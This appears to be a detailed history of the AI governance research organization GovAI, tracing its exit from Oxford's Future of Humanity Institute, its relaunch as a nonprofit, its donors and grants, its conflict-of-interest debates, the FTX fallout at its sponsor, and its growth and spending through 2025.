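In 2021 Dafoe had an opportunity to take a senior role at DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The university told GovAI that he couldn't hold appointments at both Oxford and DeepMind. GovAI's place at Oxford as an affiliated research centre depended on his university post, so the centre would lose that place if he took the job.

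GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit. When it announced the plan, it was still choosing a board, raising money and setting up the organization. Dafoe would remain a co-leader while working at DeepMind, which immediately raised questions about conflicts of interest. A colleague would do most of the setup work. GovAI expected five people from FHI to be prominently involved, if the university approved: Toby Ord, Ben Garfinkel, Alexis Carlier, Toby Shevlane and Anne le Roux.

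It gave three reasons for preferring a nonprofit, and said it had considered setting one up even before the DeepMind offer.

- A nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead. After the 308 emails this hardly needs explaining, although a new organization also has to do the payroll, accounts and legal work that a university does for its departments.
- It would have room for new activities. GovAI was looking for people with experience in grantmaking and running events as well as research, and it would have been hard to run a grantmaking program under the faculty's procedures.
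- Most of its members already worked elsewhere, at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI's figures support this: at the end of 2020 it had 21 affiliates and collaborators and only nine core researchers.

The last reason also made leaving cheaper. GovAI expected other institutions to keep employing most of the people it worked with, so a new charity wouldn't have to take on thirty salaries. It could keep the network together with a small staff.

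GovAI could have tried to stay at Oxford if Dafoe had turned down the job, or if someone else with an Oxford appointment had taken over as director. It didn't say whether it considered either option. Replacing Dafoe would have been difficult, because he was a political scientist and FHI, Sandberg writes, could almost never make senior appointments from outside philosophy. There was also a hiring freeze, so GovAI would probably have needed someone already at Oxford. Ord, a philosopher, might have been formally eligible, but he had his own research on existential risk.

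### How much of the exit the money explains

GovAI didn't leave Oxford for lack of money. In January 2021, FHI still had at least £3.4 million of the 2018 maximum uncommitted, and Open Philanthropy had shown that it would fund GovAI by name through a charity. Open Philanthropy's support made leaving easier, because it knew GovAI's work well and was used to paying it by another route. Most university teams that lose their official status couldn't count on such a donor. GovAI still had to raise money for the new organization, though Open Philanthropy was likely to contribute.

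The end of the 2018 award may also have affected the decision. The award ran for three years, until around the middle of 2021, so GovAI had less to lose by leaving then than in 2019. Nobody involved has given this as a reason.

The faculty's rules are a better explanation, and Sandberg also writes that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions". He wrote this three years later, in a report on an institute that those restrictions had helped to close. GovAI's explanation at the time began with Dafoe's job and mentioned administration as background. GovAI may have been tactful because it still needed the university's approval for several people to take part. But the rules alone don't explain why GovAI left when it did. The administrative problems were years old by 2021, and FHI's other teams stayed under the same faculty.

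On this evidence, Dafoe's job offer triggered GovAI's departure, but Oxford's restrictions were the main reason it responded by leaving. Without the offer, GovAI might well have stayed at Oxford for another year or two. When a centre's director takes another job, the university normally appoints a new one. The rules made that unattractive and perhaps impossible for GovAI, which already had a nonprofit in mind. The funding mattered mostly because it made leaving a realistic option.

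### What happened to the rest of FHI

FHI kept losing people. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which Ough has read, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

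By June 2022, FHI had only as many staff as in 2017. That month it lost Tanya Singh, a senior operations staff member who had sometimes worked 22-hour days. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated. He couldn't contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI, and staff told Ough that the university wouldn't discuss FHI's future with anyone except its director. In August the university concluded that Bostrom wasn't a racist and that his apology was sincere.

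FHI's senior staff looked for a way to save the institute. They discussed hiring a chief executive to manage it under Bostrom's research leadership, moving to an Oxford college or the physics department, and leaving the university as GovAI had done. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed the following April. Bostrom said the university explained that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had played any part, and the university said it hadn't. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

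FHI's experience may indicate what would have happened to GovAI had it stayed. The restrictions would certainly have applied to GovAI too, and it's hard to see how it could have grown while the faculty was refusing most new staff. FHI's decline also shows that committed donors couldn't protect a group whose host no longer wanted to expand it.

But GovAI and the rest of FHI differed in more than their choice of host. Bostrom's email and suspension were specific to FHI, as were some of the complaints about its management. GovAI was also FHI's largest team, so its departure accounts for some of the fall in FHI's staff and left fewer people to argue for the institute's survival. The Global Priorities Institute was another young research group in the faculty with an interest in humanity's long-term future, but it was still operating there when Ough wrote in November 2024. He describes it as less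 zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

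## Starting again as a nonprofit, 2021 to 2022

GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit on 29 October 2021. Ben Garfinkel, who had been in the group since its time at Yale, became acting director. Allan Dafoe became president, advising GovAI and joining some of its research projects while he ran DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. The Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the Effective Ventures group, was the fiscal sponsor. GovAI described the sponsorship as temporary, though it lasted until 2024.

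The new organization's office was in the same Oxford building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Garfinkel ran the nonprofit while still a research fellow at FHI, where he led the team continuing AI governance research at the university.

Besides Garfinkel and Dafoe, the core team had eight members, including Robert Trager, Joslyn Barnhart and Eoghan Stafford, who had come as visitors in 2020. Toby Shevlane was about to join. GovAI also listed eighteen affiliates. It wasn't paying all of these people, but the numbers are close to those from its last full year at Oxford, so it seems to have kept most of its network.

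### The money raised in 2021

In the annual report for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had raised $3.8 million for its work "in the coming years". He thanked five sources: Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn (through SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and an unnamed donor who gave through Effective Giving, an organization that advises large donors. He didn't say how much each gave, but three of them published their grants.

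Open Philanthropy gave by far the largest grant, $2,537,600 over two years, through the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its page for a later grant dates this one to December 2021. The grant was more than five times the size of the May 2020 grant. GovAI almost certainly counted it in the $3.8 million total, of which it would make up about two thirds. The other published grants from 2021 come to less than $1.3 million, so without Open Philanthropy the remaining two donors would have had to give around $2.5 million between them.

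Open Philanthropy gave the money for "building the field of AI governance research", and GovAI planned to spend it on research and on training people who wanted to enter the field. This was slightly narrower than general support, but research and training were most of what GovAI did, so the stated purpose can't have limited its spending much.

Tallinn gave GovAI $591,000 in general support, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Six evaluators each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the donors decided how far to trust each evaluator. Software combined these judgments into suggested grants, which the donors could adjust. SFF designed the process to favor projects that at least one evaluator was excited about, so the grant doesn't show that all six thought highly of GovAI.

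Two smaller SFF grants had come earlier in the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $253,000 from Tallinn for Trager and Barnhart's work with GovAI, and $17,000 from Jed McCaleb. Both went through BERI, an arrangement GovAI no longer needed once it had its own sponsor.

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, helped pay to set up the nonprofit. GovAI asked for $257,000 for three months of Markus Anderljung's salary, legal and other expenses, and its first two hires. Another funder had covered $80,000, so the fund gave the remaining $177,000 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, guessed that GovAI had achieved most through the people it trained. She worried that it might attract fewer such people without Oxford's prestige, but hoped its reputation and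 links to FHI would compensate.

The same fund gave $231,608 to Noemi Dreksler, GovAI's survey researcher, for two years of surveys of experts and the public. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's grant record, *Noemi Dreksler*, dates the grant to October 2021 and lists it under her name, so a search for grants to GovAI won't find it.

| Donor | Amount | Purpose | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
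| Open Philanthropy | $2,537,600 | Building the field, over two years | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Jaan Tallinn | $591,000 | General support | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Jaan Tallinn | $253,000 | Trager and Barnhart's work with GovAI | BERI |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $231,608 | Surveys | Noemi Dreksler |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $177,000 | Setting up the nonprofit | Not stated |
| Jed McCaleb | $17,000 | General support | BERI |

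These six grants add up to $3.81 million, about the same as GovAI's total. The match must be a coincidence, because counting all six would leave almost nothing for the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the unnamed donor. GovAI probably left out the grants for Dreksler and for Trager and Barnhart, which come to about $485,000. If so, the two donors without published amounts gave close to $0.5 million together.

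EA Forum contributors compiled funding totals in July 2022. Their figure of over $600,000 from SFF is Tallinn's $591,000 plus McCaleb's $17,000, and their figure for Effective Altruism Funds includes only the setup grant. Adding the grants for named researchers would raise SFF's total to $861,000 and Effective Altruism Funds' to about $409,000.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit that had around $200 million in assets in July 2022, according to its EA Forum entry. It already had a connection to Dafoe's work through the Cooperative AI Foundation, to which it committed $15 million in May 2021. Garfinkel described the foundation as a result of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper by Dafoe and others.

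Some of GovAI's five donors were connected through shared funding or people. Tallinn also gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 in the first half of 2021. Oliver Habryka evaluated applications in both of that year's SFF rounds and co-wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, although she wrote that her views on the fund's grants were her own.

The same people were advising several of GovAI's donors, which is not very surprising in a field where so few people knew the work well enough to judge it. As a result, GovAI couldn't count on one donor to stay if another lost confidence in it.

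### How GovAI used its new freedom

Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, managing its operations and developing programs. GovAI raised $3.8 million in the year after the faculty barred FHI from raising anything.

At the relaunch, the Centre advertised for a chief of staff and research fellows. The chief of staff would report only to the director and take over many of his responsibilities, which suggests that Garfinkel was doing much of the administration himself. Research fellows could come from any discipline and would have "significant research freedom". Garfinkel's priority for 2022 was to grow the team and improve its management, and he expected to advertise a research management post later.

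In December 2021, Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, was reviewing GovAI as an option for donors. In *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"* (2021), he wrote that it was unclear how far a lack of funding, as opposed to a lack of people with the right skills, was holding GovAI back. He wasn't confident that further donations would help much.

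A rough calculation supports his doubt. Open Philanthropy's grant came to about $1.27 million a year. If each employee cost $100,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), that grant alone would pay for twelve people, more than the whole core team at the relaunch, but GovAI had to find them first. The money was more useful for letting Garfinkel offer posts lasting more than a few months.

The fellowships continued, and GovAI now planned to run them twice a year. They may have been especially useful because FHI had canceled its own summer research program in 2021. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes early-career fellows from several disciplines who each spent three months on a supervised research project. Some extended earlier work, and others took up subjects new to them. A winter fellowship followed in 2023. GovAI also expanded its policy work, as planned, and Anderljung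 announced a policy team in August 2022.

GovAI also said it would hold its first Governance of AI Conference in autumn 2022 and start awarding prizes for student research, but it is unclear whether it did either. At the relaunch, it had said it might also make grants and offer scholarships. It had warned, however, that it would spend about two years experimenting and might drop anything that didn't seem worthwhile, which its donors had left it free to do.

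### The advisory board and the conflict-of-interest policy

GovAI chose five people for its advisory board:

- Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy
- Allan Dafoe
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher
- Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In June, GovAI had said it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. It succeeded if each member is counted only under their main job. But that count leaves out other positions, and McCauley and Toner were also on the board of OpenAI, one of DeepMind's main competitors. Three of the five members therefore had a formal role at a company developing advanced AI, although McCauley and Toner oversaw OpenAI rather than worked for it.

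Cotra's seat also gave her employer, Open Philanthropy, which was GovAI's largest donor, a voice on a board whose advice GovAI had promised to follow. It isn't clear whether she had any part in Open Philanthropy's grant decisions. Her knowledge of the research was a good reason to have her on the board, but she would be in an awkward position if the board ever discussed whether GovAI relied too heavily on Open Philanthropy.

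GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy at the relaunch and later revised it. Under the revised policy, anyone with a moderate or strong conflict should stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict should also avoid offering opinions or other input that might bias it. The rules apply to affiliates as well as staff, so they should cover board members. GovAI doesn't define "moderate" or "strong", which leaves a good deal to the judgment of the people involved.

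The director has the final say on most decisions, and the policy cites Dafoe's DeepMind job as a reason to be careful. The original version of the policy said, "We do not currently accept funding from private companies." GovAI also promised to refuse any donation it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy.

### The question about DeepMind

The policy was partly a response to a public challenge. When GovAI announced in June 2021 that Dafoe would co-lead the new organization while working at DeepMind, an EA Forum commenter called ofer asked whether GovAI would continue to study how states should regulate AI companies. Because such regulation could cost DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, money, ofer saw a severe conflict of interest in any work GovAI did or avoided on the subject.

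The commenter quoted GovAI's research agenda, which included the legal tools a state could use to control AI companies and how those companies might respond. How would having a DeepMind employee as co-leader affect that part of the agenda?

GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. Most of its work had been foundational, but over the previous year or two it had produced more research that could lead to concrete advice for policymakers. It described its policy work as "fairly (small c) conservative", in that it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It hadn't yet decided how to handle conflicts of interest, but expected to have the rule about the board's composition and a rule on recusal. For example, if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were, anyone with a clear conflict would take no part in the decision.

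A ranking is an easy case because everyone can see that Dafoe shouldn't be involved. Recusal helps less with the commenter's other worry, that GovAI might avoid certain work. A researcher might drop an idea for a paper on making companies legally liable for accidents after a discouraging chat with a colleague who admires Dafoe, and there would be no decision from which Dafoe could have recused himself.

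GovAI's description of its past work doesn't settle this either. Rarely taking a position on regulation makes an organization unlikely to annoy an AI company, but GovAI already took this approach before Dafoe's move, so his new job can't be the original reason.

By October, Garfinkel was in charge and Dafoe had moved from co-leader to president. This change probably did more than the recusal rule to address the commenter's concern, though the comment may not have prompted it. But Dafoe later chaired the advisory board, which was due to take over final authority from the sponsor's trustees once GovAI became independent. The plan was therefore for a DeepMind employee to chair the body that oversaw the director.

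After the relaunch, GovAI returned to the discussion, linked to its new policy and asked the commenter for their thoughts. The commenter welcomed its openness about its donors and made several suggestions:

- GovAI should rule out company money permanently. Even the possibility of a future donation could influence what it wrote about a company.
- It should make clear whether "private companies" included companies listed on the stock market, such as Alphabet.
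- It should perhaps accept money from outside the effective altruism movement only if every board member agreed. Whether a donation might compromise GovAI is a subjective question, and people who want the money may be too quick to decide that it won't.

The commenter also recommended an interview with Mohamed Abdalla about his paper on the Grey Hoodie Project, which compares technology companies' influence on academic research with that of tobacco companies.

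GovAI apparently didn't answer these points in the discussion, but its revised policy clarified the second one by replacing "private companies" with "for-profit organisations". The policy kept "currently", so the ban wasn't permanent, and it didn't add a requirement that the board agree unanimously.

The third suggestion also has a weakness, since it treats effective altruist donors as safe. A company that gave GovAI $50,000 would have had much less influence over it than Open Philanthropy, whose funding GovAI could hardly do without.

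In January 2022 the commenter withdrew one claim, that Alphabet had to try to maximize its share price. After checking who controlled the company's votes and what its guidelines required of directors, they concluded that the claim was between inaccurate and wrong. They added that this didn't affect their main points. That seems right, because a company may dislike a proposed regulation, and its employees may know this, even if it has no legal duty to maximize its share price.

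### The anonymous donor

The same commenter also read GovAI's annual report, posted that month, which originally named the organization that had given through Effective Giving. The commenter couldn't find much about it and asked GovAI to say more. They also pointed out that the conflict-of-interest page still listed only three funders: Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds.

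GovAI agreed with the commenter that the page needed updating. It explained that the donor wanted to be anonymous, but the original grant letter had failed to mention this. GovAI had therefore now removed the name from the report. It confirmed that the donor was a nonprofit whose own funding came from outside the AI industry. The commenter then removed the name from their question too.

This answered the most important question, assuming GovAI was right about where the donor's money came from. Outsiders can't verify that, and the donor could have had other interests that would matter to a reader of GovAI's research. GovAI could have required an independent check on anonymous donors or refused their money, but either policy might have cost it donations.

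The anonymous donor probably gave a modest amount. If GovAI's $3.8 million included the setup money and the grants from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, the donor and the Center for Emerging Risk Research together gave at most about $0.5 million, or 13% of the total.

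## Growth under a sponsor and legal separation, 2022 to 2024

GovAI hired quickly after it received its 2021 funding. By June 2022 it had begun to hire Research Scholars in addition to its fellows and policy team, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022). Research Scholars hold one-year posts and pursue their own research agendas, much as FHI's scholars had done for two years. GovAI recruited eight more over the next year. It also chose 18 fellows for winter 2024, five more than in its largest earlier group, as it reported in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023).

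These people worked for a project of Effective Ventures, mostly within its UK charity. Toby Ord and Tasha McCauley, who were on GovAI's advisory board, were also trustees of that charity, so they had legal authority over the project they advised. Ord resigned as a trustee in July 2022. In November 2022, one of Effective Ventures' larger donors went bankrupt.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A US jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The exchange had funded the FTX Foundation, which gave large sums to projects connected with effective altruism.

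One trustee of Effective Ventures' UK charity was the foundation's chief executive, and another was an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking fund. The charity reported the bankruptcy to its regulator, the Charity Commission, on 19 November, and the Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) is the fullest independent account of what followed.

The UK charity was holding £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. Its trustees set this money aside and kept the two trustees with FTX connections out of the discussions. The National Crime Agency also granted them a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who have to deal with money they suspect is criminal.

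Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the inquiry, saying it had found no wrongdoing. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly, but it also found weaknesses from before the collapse. Until October 2022, new trustees didn't have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The charity didn't always follow its financial procedures, or review them regularly as its income grew. That income had roughly tripled in a year, from £18.6 million to £55.7 million, and the charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

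GovAI had left Oxford partly because the university's administration did too much checking. The charity that then hosted it had not been checking enough. The Commission found no harm to any project as a result, and the charity had fixed most of the problem by 2024.

Effective Ventures settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate in late 2023. Its UK and US charities together repaid $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The UK charity's share was about $4.2 million, or £3.3 million.

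GovAI's money was probably never in much danger. Donors had given it for GovAI's work, so the sponsor couldn't simply use it for something else. The UK charity also had about £11.8 million in free reserves in June 2022, more than three times what it eventually repaid. But for a year, anyone donating to GovAI had to send the money to a charity that was under investigation and had an unsettled debt to the creditors of a fraudulent company. Effective Ventures seems to have known that this worried people, because it stressed that new donations wouldn't go towards the settlement.

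### Whether GovAI had FTX money

FTX does not appear to have been a major funder of GovAI, though the evidence is mostly indirect. While Effective Ventures was still its sponsor, GovAI listed its main institutional donors on its conflict-of-interest page, and FTX wasn't among them. The settlement covered money that Effective Ventures received in 2022, whereas GovAI had raised its first $3.8 million in 2021.

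Some of the sponsor's projects depended on FTX. The trustees wrote that the affected projects, which they didn't name, had found other donors or cut their planned spending. They charged the whole UK settlement to restricted funds, which are set aside for particular purposes, so FTX may well have given the money for specific projects.

GovAI was adding scholars and fellows in the months after the collapse, so it doesn't look like a project that had just lost a major donor. It may still have received a small gift, since it listed only its main donors and some of its donors were anonymous. It may also have been promised a grant that never arrived, which wouldn't appear in anyone's accounts.

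FTX's collapse may have affected GovAI more through its other donors. Effective Ventures' projects had to replace the lost money, and Open Philanthropy was the obvious donor to ask. By 2023 Effective Ventures' UK charity depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding, which its trustees listed as a risk. Because GovAI relied on the same donor, a sharp cut in Open Philanthropy's grants might have forced it to find new money while its sponsor was also cutting back.

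### The grants of 2022 to 2024

After the large grant of December 2021, Open Philanthropy gave little money through grants that named GovAI until May 2023. Longterm Wiki lists two small grants from September 2022, one for a workshop on computing power and one for a research assistant. Nearly all the later grants were for general support.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $51,000 | Compute strategy workshop |
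| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $19,000 | Research assistant |
| First half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $116,000 | General support |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | General support |
| July 2023 | SFF | $5,000 | General support |
| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | General support over two years |
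| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $600,000 | General support over three years |

The May 2023 grant is the hardest to count. Open Philanthropy listed it at $1.5 million after an update in March 2024, while Good Ventures lists it at $3 million after another update in July 2024. Open Philanthropy apparently added $1.5 million to the existing grant, as it had done several times with the 2018 award to FHI. The March update presumably changed an earlier figure as well, but neither donor states what it was. A list of grants compiled in spring 2024 could therefore have been accurate then but now be $1.5 million short.

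The revision also changes how GovAI's funding seems to have grown. By award date, Open Philanthropy gave $3 million in 2023 and $3.5 million in 2024, a modest increase. But it decided on at least $1.5 million of the 2023 grant in 2024. If each revision was an increase, it committed at most $1.5 million in 2023 and at least $5 million in 2024, more than three times as much. Garfinkel probably experienced something closer to this steeper growth as he planned his hiring.

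It's also easy to miscount the two grants from November 2024. They have the same title, month and purpose, so a careful person tidying a spreadsheet might delete one as a duplicate. Open Philanthropy describes the $400,000 grant on its own page. The text for the $600,000 grant, in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*, explains that it is separate from the other. (The database marks this entry as having failed a source check, so the amount is a little less certain.)

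Open Philanthropy doesn't explain why it made two grants, each averaging $200,000 a year. Together they would pay for two or three researchers for two years, and about half as many in the third. Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant in October 2024 but didn't specify a period in its notice. The main advantage of the smaller grants may have been that GovAI could rely on them for longer.

In its accounts for the year to June 2022, Effective Ventures' UK charity listed £520,617 to GovAI among its grants to institutions, although GovAI was by then one of its own projects. The list doesn't give a purpose. Part of the sum may be money that other donors had already announced as grants to GovAI, so adding it to the table could count the same money twice.

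### Why GovAI left Effective Ventures

In November 2023 the UK charity's trustees decided to turn all its sponsored projects into independent organizations. They expected this to take one to two years, didn't plan to sponsor new projects afterwards, and thought the charity would close in 2025 or later.

Effective Ventures said that sharing a legal entity had helped its projects start more easily, but that FTX's collapse had made the drawbacks of centralization clearer. Under the shared structure, a legal claim over one donor's money affected every project. Many of the projects were also established enough by then to manage on their own. Effective Ventures announced the decision only once it considered the FTX matter resolved.

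The announcement named the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, but not GovAI. Ryan Carey, commenting on *EV updates* (2023), asked what would happen to groups not listed on Effective Ventures' website, and gave GovAI as an example. The trustees' decision covered every project the UK charity sponsored, so GovAI would have had to leave in any case.

GovAI had planned to leave since 2021, when it called the arrangement temporary, so FTX's collapse can't have been the original reason for the separation. The collapse may have delayed GovAI's departure, since the sponsor's lawyers and finance staff had to deal with an inquiry and a settlement. But Longview Philanthropy, another of the sponsor's projects, was able to leave early, on 1 February 2024. For GovAI, the main effect of the decision to close the sponsor was to set a deadline for leaving.

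GovAI completed its separation during 2024. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, announced in December 2023 that it would leave its sponsor and finished separating in 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). GovAI may have taken less time because it was smaller and had been preparing for longer.

Leaving the sponsor also cost money. Open Philanthropy recommended $460,000 to help the Centre for Effective Altruism leave, plus another grant to the sponsor's US charity for the same purpose, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024). No published grant to GovAI has this purpose, but GovAI didn't need one because it could spend its general support on lawyers. Open Philanthropy's extra $1.5 million appeared in July 2024, in the middle of the separation, and may have covered some of GovAI's costs.

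### The new legal structure

Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* names the US parent in GovAI's new structure as Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc. The parent has its own 501(c)(3) status and wholly controls the UK company limited by guarantee. The members of such a company promise to pay a small sum if it closes with debts, and whoever controls the membership can usually appoint its directors.

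Effective Ventures once had the opposite arrangement, with a UK charity controlling a US one. After the two separated in December 2022, GovAI was a joint project of two independent charities, each with its own board. GovAI's new structure gave it a single board with final authority.

GovAI doesn't explain why it put its parent organization in the United States when most of its staff were in Oxford. One likely reason is that its largest donor is American, and US foundations can give to a 501(c)(3) with less paperwork than to a foreign organization. 80,000 Hours instead set up a UK nonprofit company to run its programs and a UK registered charity to help with donations. GovAI describes its own UK entity only as a nonprofit company.

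Both GovAI entities must work exclusively for charitable, scientific and educational purposes, as the US tax status requires. US law also bars 501(c)(3) organizations from supporting political candidates and limits their lobbying. GovAI can still advise officials and publish research on proposed laws, which make up most of its policy work.

### The formal board

GovAI's advisory board became a formal board of directors, with legal power to overrule or replace the director. Allan Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left at this point. GovAI thanked them for three years of service and did not say why they left.

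The main jobs of these two members raised the clearest conflicts of interest. Had they stayed, employees of Google DeepMind and Open Philanthropy would have had votes on how GovAI was run. McCauley and Helen Toner stayed, but they had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. So by the time the board had any real power, none of its members worked for or oversaw a leading AI company, which addressed the 2021 criticism better than any recusal rule could.

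GovAI considered dozens of candidates for new directors and invited two academics to join:

- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies affect the rise and fall of great powers.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a program on AI and its risks at Cambridge, and had earlier been an administrator at FHI.

With Ord, McCauley and Toner, this made a board of five. It was more independent of GovAI's donors than the first board, at least formally, but its members still came from a fairly small circle. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had both worked at FHI, and Ord and McCauley had been trustees of GovAI's sponsor.

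The UK company has a smaller board, consisting of Ord and two GovAI employees, Markus Anderljung and the operations manager, Paul Harding. Because Garfinkel runs GovAI, two of the three directors work under him. This is fairly common for a subsidiary, but it means that any serious check on Garfinkel has to come from the American board.

### Staff and spending in 2024

GovAI grew from about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 to 30 at the end, including people in visiting positions. Much of this growth was in administration. GovAI hired a director of operations, Ryan Fugate, and three operations associates to take over the sponsor's work and help with recruitment and programs.

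GovAI names ten people hired for operations, assistant and other support posts, about the same number as its net growth in staff. Some of them may have replaced people who left, or may not have started until early 2025, so GovAI may still have added researchers. But much of the new money clearly went on running the organization. In 2021 GovAI had expected a nonprofit to have much lower overheads than Oxford. Its researchers probably did lose much less time to paperwork, but it is less clear whether the overheads cost much less.

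Its expenses for the year came to $6.07 million. GovAI published percentages, from which the dollar amounts follow:

| Type of spending | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including fellows, taxes and visas | 60% | $3.6 million |
| Operations, including events and travel | 17% | $1.0 million |
| Contract services, including legal costs | 13% | $0.8 million |
| Facilities and equipment, mainly rent | 10% | $0.6 million |

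The legal costs presumably include some of the work on the separation, in which case they should decline in later years. GovAI doesn't divide its staff costs between researchers and administrators.

GovAI spent some of the money on bringing more people into the field. It hosted 36 seasonal fellows in 2024, 50% more than in 2023, and 14 Research Scholars. Applications for the fellowships rose from 670 to 9,700, and GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 250, compared with about one in 50 for the first round in 2019. The number of experienced people available to supervise fellows seems to have been one limit on how many it could take.

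### Who paid for it

GovAI named four of its 2024 donors: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and Frank Batten IV. It also had anonymous donors, and it noted that the list was incomplete.

Open Philanthropy accounts for 98% of the money in the table of grants above. That figure is almost useless as a measure of GovAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy, because the other donors of 2024 didn't publish amounts. GovAI's spending is a better guide to how much they gave.

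From December 2021 to September 2024, Open Philanthropy's published grants to GovAI came to about $5.6 million. If GovAI spent its 2024 budget evenly over the year, it had used about $4.6 million of that budget by the end of September:

$5.6 million − $4.6 million = $1.0 million

This leaves $1.0 million of Open Philanthropy's money for 2022 and 2023. GovAI must have spent much more than that, since it had about 20 staff by the end of 2023. If it spent $4 million over the two years, which is probably a low guess, other donors would have had to provide about $3 million by September 2024. The other donors from 2021 and the SFF grants of 2023 account for less than half of this, so donors who didn't publish amounts probably gave well over $1 million.

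On these assumptions, Open Philanthropy paid for around two thirds of what GovAI spent between the start of 2022 and September 2024. That fits GovAI's earlier statement that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, and it is far below 98%. The estimate could be too low if Open Philanthropy also supported GovAI's work through grants to other organizations or individuals.

GovAI still relied heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy, for two thirds of its funding. It could probably have survived losing any other supporter by hiring more slowly, but without Open Philanthropy it would have had to shrink. Some of the other money may not have been fully independent of Open Philanthropy, since Longview advises donors who care about many of the same causes and had shared a sponsor with GovAI for two years.

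GovAI acknowledged the problem in its report for 2024. It planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025 to find a wider range of donors and reduce its reliance on the "relatively small number" who supported it. This would add another post outside research, but it would be cheap if the fundraiser succeeded. Even $500,000 a year from new donors would exceed the combined annual value of the two November grants.

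## Rapid growth and the present state of the funding, 2025 to 2026

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, its first full year without a sponsor. That was 96% more than in 2024. GovAI published rough percentages for each type of spending, and these give the following amounts:

| Type of spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including fellows, taxes and visas | $3.6 million | $7.1 million |
| Facilities and equipment, mainly rent | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
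| Operations and contract services | $1.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Total | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |

Facilities account for about 30% of the increase. Part of this was the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office, for which GovAI gives no figure. If its ordinary facilities costs doubled to $1.2 million, the fit-out also cost about $1.2 million, and total spending without it would still have grown by roughly three quarters.

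### Staff, fellows and offices

GovAI went from about 30 full-time staff to 40 during 2025, and six more people joined in January 2026. The research team grew from 11 to 17.

Staff costs nearly doubled while the number of staff rose by a third. The fellowships explain some of the difference, because GovAI counts its fellows' pay as a staff cost. It had 36 fellows in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. Each stayed for three months, so they were equivalent to about 9 full-time staff in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Adding them to the average number of staff gives about 34 full-time people in 2024 and 55 in 2025. By this measure, GovAI also paid about a fifth more per person, perhaps because it hired more senior people or had to offer London salaries.

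GovAI named eleven new operations and support staff in its report for 2025, including two hiring specialists and a general counsel. Five of them were also listed as new hires in its report for 2024, so they probably accepted their jobs in 2024 and started the following year. If so, administration accounted for less of the growth during 2024 than that year's list of new hires suggests. By the end of 2025, GovAI had deliberately hired more administrators than it needed, expecting them to be able to support up to 30 additional staff over the coming years and more than 100 fellows.

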